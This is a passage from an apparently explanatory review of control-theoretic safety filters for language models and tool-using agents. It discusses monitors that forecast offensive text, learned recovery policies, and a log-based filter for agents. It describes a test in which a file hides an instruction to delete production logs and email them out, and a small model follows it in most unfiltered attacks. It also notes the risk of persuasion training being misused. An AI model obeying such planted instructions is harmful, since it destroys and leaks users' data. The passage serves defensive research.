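The stability margin is the most interesting failure set among these vehicles because a car can lose stability without touching anything, an instant before anyone would call it a spin. But an engineer still has to derive the margin from a tyre model. The runway failure is defined by distance to the edge, and the Go1's contact signal comes from a simulator that computes every contact. The humanoid's failure conditions covered balance as well as collisions, so of these examples they come closest to defining failure by posture.

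None of these studies needed people to label failures. For failures that do need labels, the hardware evidence comes from slow-moving robot arms at a table, such as the one with the bag of sweets, where a mistake does little harm. The failures studied on faster machines are better defined. None of the studies combines a fast machine with failures that people have to label, for example by teaching a running robot from labelled images not to frighten the people it passes.

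## Does the method carry over to language models and software agents?

A conversation can also lead to harm even when no single reply is harmful. In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac propose combining control theory with generative AI safety. They give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, the child may pick a metal one and later put it in the microwave. A safety filter would change the earlier reply to ask for a microwave-safe bowl.

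Bajcsy and Fisac describe the conversation as a game. The state z is the chatbot's internal representation of the exchange, the action a is its next reply, and the user's response h takes the place of the disturbance:

V(z) = max over a of min over h of min{ ℓ(z), E[V(z′)] },

where E averages over what the chatbot may observe before it reaches the next state z′. The designer decides which responses h to allow. If users may do anything at all, a child who has been told to take a microwave-safe bowl may still microwave a metal one, and hardly any advice about food counts as safe. A designer can exclude such behaviour, for example by assuming that users don't knowingly harm themselves, but the guarantee then covers only users who fit the assumption.

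Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem extends the proof for safety filters to this game, with the same conditions on the starting state and the disturbance. The fallback policy does not have to be the best possible, as long as the filter correctly predicts whether that policy can still prevent failure. Their proposal includes no working filter. They expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, because a learned model's uncertainty is hard to measure exactly.

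### What a robot has and a language agent lacks

Two numbers fully describe the state of the braking car. A language model's next word depends on all of the text so far, which grows with every word, and the outcome of a conversation also depends on what the user believes and intends. Physics gives the car's dynamics, but nobody has an equation for how a person reacts to advice. Failures are also harder to detect, since a driving simulator records every collision but a chatbot may get no evidence that its investment tip ruined someone financially. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore distinguish true failures from those the AI system can infer, and their filter protects only against the failures it can infer.

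Three later systems fill these gaps. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents BRT-Align, which forecasts offensive text and steers the model away from it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) trains a filter called ReGuard on the consequences of a model's actions. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses logs to compute a filter for software agents.

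| | BRT-Align | ReGuard | Filter from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A vector inside the language model | A written description of the situation | A few yes-or-no facts |
| Source of the dynamics | Recorded responses | A simulator | Recorded tool calls |
| Failure | Text that a classifier calls offensive | A collision or an overspent budget | An irreversible act that an engineer has listed |
| Later actions that V assumes | The model's own | The best available | The worst that the filter permits |

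### Forecasting offensive text

A language model generates text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. It processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a vector. Karnik and Bansal use the latest token's vector at layer 20 as the latent state z. They assume *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so the prompt determines the whole response.

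The failure classifier, which other researchers had trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability c that a text is offensive. The margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c, so a text with c = 0.9 has a margin of −0.4. The value follows the discounted safety equation without a maximum over actions, with γ = 0.99 and V = ℓ at the last token. For each of five open models, Karnik and Bansal trained a small network on the model's responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful content. They also trained a simpler version that predicts only the margin of the finished response.

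On Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98% of the responses that turned out offensive and passed 75% of the others. The simpler version flagged 96% and passed 84%. Two earlier control-based methods were useless as monitors here because one flagged nearly everything and the other flagged almost nothing.

Even if 75% of inoffensive responses pass, there are many false alarms, because most responses are inoffensive. About 14% of Llama2-7b's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. If the same error rates apply to those responses, 1,000 of them produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. Some of the false alarms may occur because V tracks the worst moment of a response, while the score depends on the finished text. For example, a response that quotes an insult and then condemns it can have a negative margin halfway through and a positive one at the end.

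Karnik and Bansal report that the monitor flags risk 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. Their table gives the position of the first alarm, which lies between the 7th and the 13th token depending on the model, but not the position of the offensive words. The warning time is the gap between the two, so an alarm at token 8 gives ten tokens of warning if the insult comes at token 18 and none if it comes at token 8.

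### Steering the model elsewhere

When V is at or below a threshold α, the filter tries random changes to z within a radius R and applies the one that gives the highest V. Otherwise it makes no change. The table's second to fifth columns cover only prompts that led to an offensive response without steering. "Coherence" is the similarity between the vectors for the prompt and the response, and "earlier method" is the better of the two competing control-based methods. The last column covers all prompts and comes from a single training run per model.

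| Model | Made inoffensive | Earlier method | Coherence | Coherence, earlier method | Offensive, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 8.0% → 3.2% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 48% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 9.9% → 4.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 38% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 7.5% → 3.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 30% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.9% → 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 1.9% → 1.7% |

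The results in the last column are less impressive than the second column suggests. Steering repaired 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive responses. If it had changed nothing else, the share of offensive responses would have fallen from 1.9% to about 0.6%, but it fell only to 1.7%, so steering probably also made some inoffensive responses offensive. The two earlier methods each repaired 40% of this model's offensive responses, yet the overall share rose slightly, to 2.0%. Apparently almost any disturbance of the model's internal state repairs some responses and makes others offensive, so the 67% is best compared with the earlier methods' 40% rather than with zero.

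The disturbances can also be large. For Qwen2-1.5B, the chosen radius was 100, although the longest vector Karnik and Bansal found at that layer had a length of 80. The rule selects the change that gives the highest V within the radius, not the smallest change that would be enough, which may explain some of the loss in coherence. In one example, Llama2-7b's unsteered response described sexual violence, while the steered response was an inoffensive but nonsensical question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal also chose the radius and threshold using the BeaverTails test set, one of the three sets on which they report results.

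### Is the failure really unavoidable?

Karnik and Bansal write that a harmful completion is inevitable when V is negative, but this is true only if nobody intervenes. Their own steering made between 54% and 85% of the offensive responses inoffensive. Without a maximum over actions, V describes what one policy will do, as it did for the four-legged robot's agile policy. Under greedy decoding, the prompt already fixes the text, and V predicts how that text will be judged. This can be useful because the prediction is available before the text is generated, but it doesn't identify states from which no intervention could help.

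The forecast also uses less information than the model does. A language model stores vectors for every earlier token and uses them to pick the next one, whereas z contains only the latest vector. Two texts with similar latest vectors can therefore continue differently. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that z is only a partial view of the state. If the model samples tokens by probability instead of always picking the most likely one, the same prompt can lead to both offensive and inoffensive responses, and the equation no longer describes a single future.

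Another weakness is that the same classifier defines failure, labels the training data and scores the steered responses. An offensive response that the classifier misses therefore counts as a success, and steering towards a high predicted margin may even favour such responses. Human raters or a second classifier would have provided a stronger test.

Offensiveness is also a narrow definition of harm. One of the test sets, UltraSafety, contains 3,000 prompts written as harmful instructions, but the classifier labeled only 0.4% to 4.1% of the five models' unsteered responses to them as offensive. For example, a politely worded recipe for poison would probably have a positive margin. Karnik and Bansal say their experiments also leave out misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and attacks that bypass a model's safeguards.

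### Learning to recover

ReGuard's failure set is defined by outcomes rather than words. In the driving task, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and every half second a language model chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The model receives a written description of the car's position, heading and distances to the obstacles. During training, the simulator computes the margin from the car's true position.

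Pandya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on the discounted reach-avoid equation. This equation includes the maximum over actions, so training produces a recovery policy along with a monitor. The table shows how often the car reached the goal when each model did all the steering. The first row is for a small network given the same kind of training, but with the privileged state as input instead of text.

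| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard performed only slightly worse when working from text than when given the privileged state. The gap between ReGuard and the larger models is harder to interpret, because ReGuard had trained on this task for 66 hours and the others received only a prompt. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and none of these models is current, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would drive.

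ReGuard's monitor performs less well than its recovery policy. The monitor accepted 99% of the actions after which the policy would have kept the car safe, but identified only 56% of those after which the policy would have failed. An exact solution of the discounted reach-avoid equation would not judge any of those failing actions safe, so the errors come from learning. GPT-5 identified 92% of the actions from which it would not have recovered, but it accepted only 2% of the safe ones, so its warnings carried little information.

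### Why a warning about the next step comes too late

Many existing guardrails judge one output at a time. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Pandya and colleagues trained an equivalent for the driving task, labelling an action as unsafe if the car would be in a collision or off the road immediately afterwards.

In the driving task, such labels can miss a collision that has become unavoidable. At the scale used in the prompts, the obstacles have a radius of 10 metres, the car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres, and each action moves the car about 5 metres. A car heading straight for the centre of an obstacle has to start turning at least 8.4 metres from its edge to avoid it. Suppose the car is 10 metres from the edge and the language model proposes to go straight. Half a second later the car is 5 metres from the edge and has hit nothing,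 so the label is "safe", but no steering can now prevent the collision.

Pandya and colleagues paired this monitor with a recovery policy trained on the actions of the privileged driver. When that policy steered all the time, the car failed in only 16.2% of runs. But as a fallback for the next-step monitor, it barely improved the success rate, because it often took over too late to recover. ReGuard trained its monitor and recovery policy together, and the combination had the highest success rate with each of three Llama models as the driver, without retraining for each model.

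The next-step monitor without a recovery policy had the lowest failure rate. Its only response to danger was to stop, and the simulation ended before the collision, whereas a real car moving at 10 metres per second would have kept going.

### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping task, the model had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and ReGuard's untrained base model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to distinguish these methods. The task is also simple, because removing the most expensive items first solves every cart that can be solved. In Pandya and colleagues' example, the cart starts over budget, and only the total at checkout counts. The task therefore tests whether the model can reach a target by a deadline more than whether it can avoid failure.

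The third task is closer to the chatbot and the child, because the model can only give advice. Another language model played the driver. When ReGuard gave advice only if its monitor classified the driver's plan as unsafe, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver instructed to listen only to urgent advice, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capitals, and the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the task tests its ability to persuade the driver, not to work out what to do.

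That is useful when the obstacle is real. But the same training could produce a system that persuades people to act against their own interests, a misuse Bajcsy and Fisac warn about. The simulated driver is also a fixed model, so the learned value reflects how that driver responds to advice, not the worst a person might do.

### A filter computed from logs

Software agents act by calling tools, for instance to read, delete or send files, and some of these calls can't be undone. Baheri and Wei reduce the agent's transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for a change. The actions are types of tool call, plus a call that stops the task and hands control to a person.

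Let S_k(s) be the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure over the next k calls. Baheri and Wei work with the probability of harm, which is 1 − S_k(s). In the form used here, S is 0 in the failure set and 1 once the agent has stopped, and elsewhere

S_k(s) = min over permitted a of min over q of Σ q(s′) S_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and q assigns them probabilities compatible with the logs. The minimum over actions turns the agent itself into the opponent. A guarantee computed this way covers every agent that acts through the filter, so an operator can replace the language model without repeating the analysis. To obtain a filter, a program removes permitted actions until the risk from the starting state is within a chosen budget.

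The second minimum accounts for limited data. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and all 4,000 records of that call show the harmless one. With 100 combinations of state and action to cover at 95% confidence, Baheri and Wei's formula still allows a probability of harm of about 3.2%. If there are fewer records than the engineer committed to in advance, the formula allows any probability. Another filter treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, so it gave unseen harms a probability of zero. It certified that there was no risk, but an adversarial agent behind it caused harm every time.

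Baheri and Wei tested their filter in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 models, each at two settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the seven agents caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of runs, depending on the agent. With the filter, no agent caused harm in 1,050 runs. The largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks when unfiltered, and the filter blocked all 39 attempted deletions without lowering the model's 55.3% success rate. A smaller model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, after the filter blocked its first attempt, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

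These results are strong evidence that the filter works when its description of the file system is right, but they don't test whether an engineer could describe a real system equally well. The engineer has to list every result a call can have, and omitting one breaks the guarantee. The facts must also include everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission in four of the seven cases it could check. They stress that such a test can show that a set of facts is incomplete but never prove it complete.

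The filter also works only if stopping is always safe, which is a reasonable assumption for an agent that tidies files but not for one that steers a car.

### Users, sentences and harm that nobody records

None of the three systems treats the user as Bajcsy and Fisac proposed. BRT-Align analyses a single response, ReGuard's driver is a fixed model, and the filter from logs treats the agent as its opponent and assumes the environment doesn't adapt to it. Engineers can measure how much rain weakens a car's brakes, but they have no comparable way to measure what a person might type next. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate possible user responses. The guarantee would then cover only users whose behaviour the model can imitate, and someone trying to get around the filter has a reason to behave differently.

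The number of possible replies is another obstacle. The driving task has only three actions, but Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. That allows more than 10¹⁰² sequences of 20 tokens, too many for any algorithm to compare. When ReGuard gives advice, it considers only tokens that are already likely under its base model. This keeps the sentences readable, but if the base model would almost never produce the only reply that would prevent harm, training will not find that reply.

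Defining failure may be the hardest part. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest drawing the definition from explicit rules, the common sense that language models have absorbed from training data, direct feedback from users (such as a report of an allergy), and cues in a user's behaviour. In one of their examples, a harmless-looking conversation about making popcorn led GPT-4 to warn that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They call this evidence anecdotal, and there is reason for caution because vision-language models missed almost half of the failures in robot images.

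Learning the failure set from labels requires someone to see the outcome. The latent safety filter can learn from labels of spilled sweets because the camera shows them on the table. A chatbot transcript ends before the child puts the bowl in the microwave, so to label the conversation as a failure, someone would have to find out what happened in the kitchen and connect it to the chatbot's reply.
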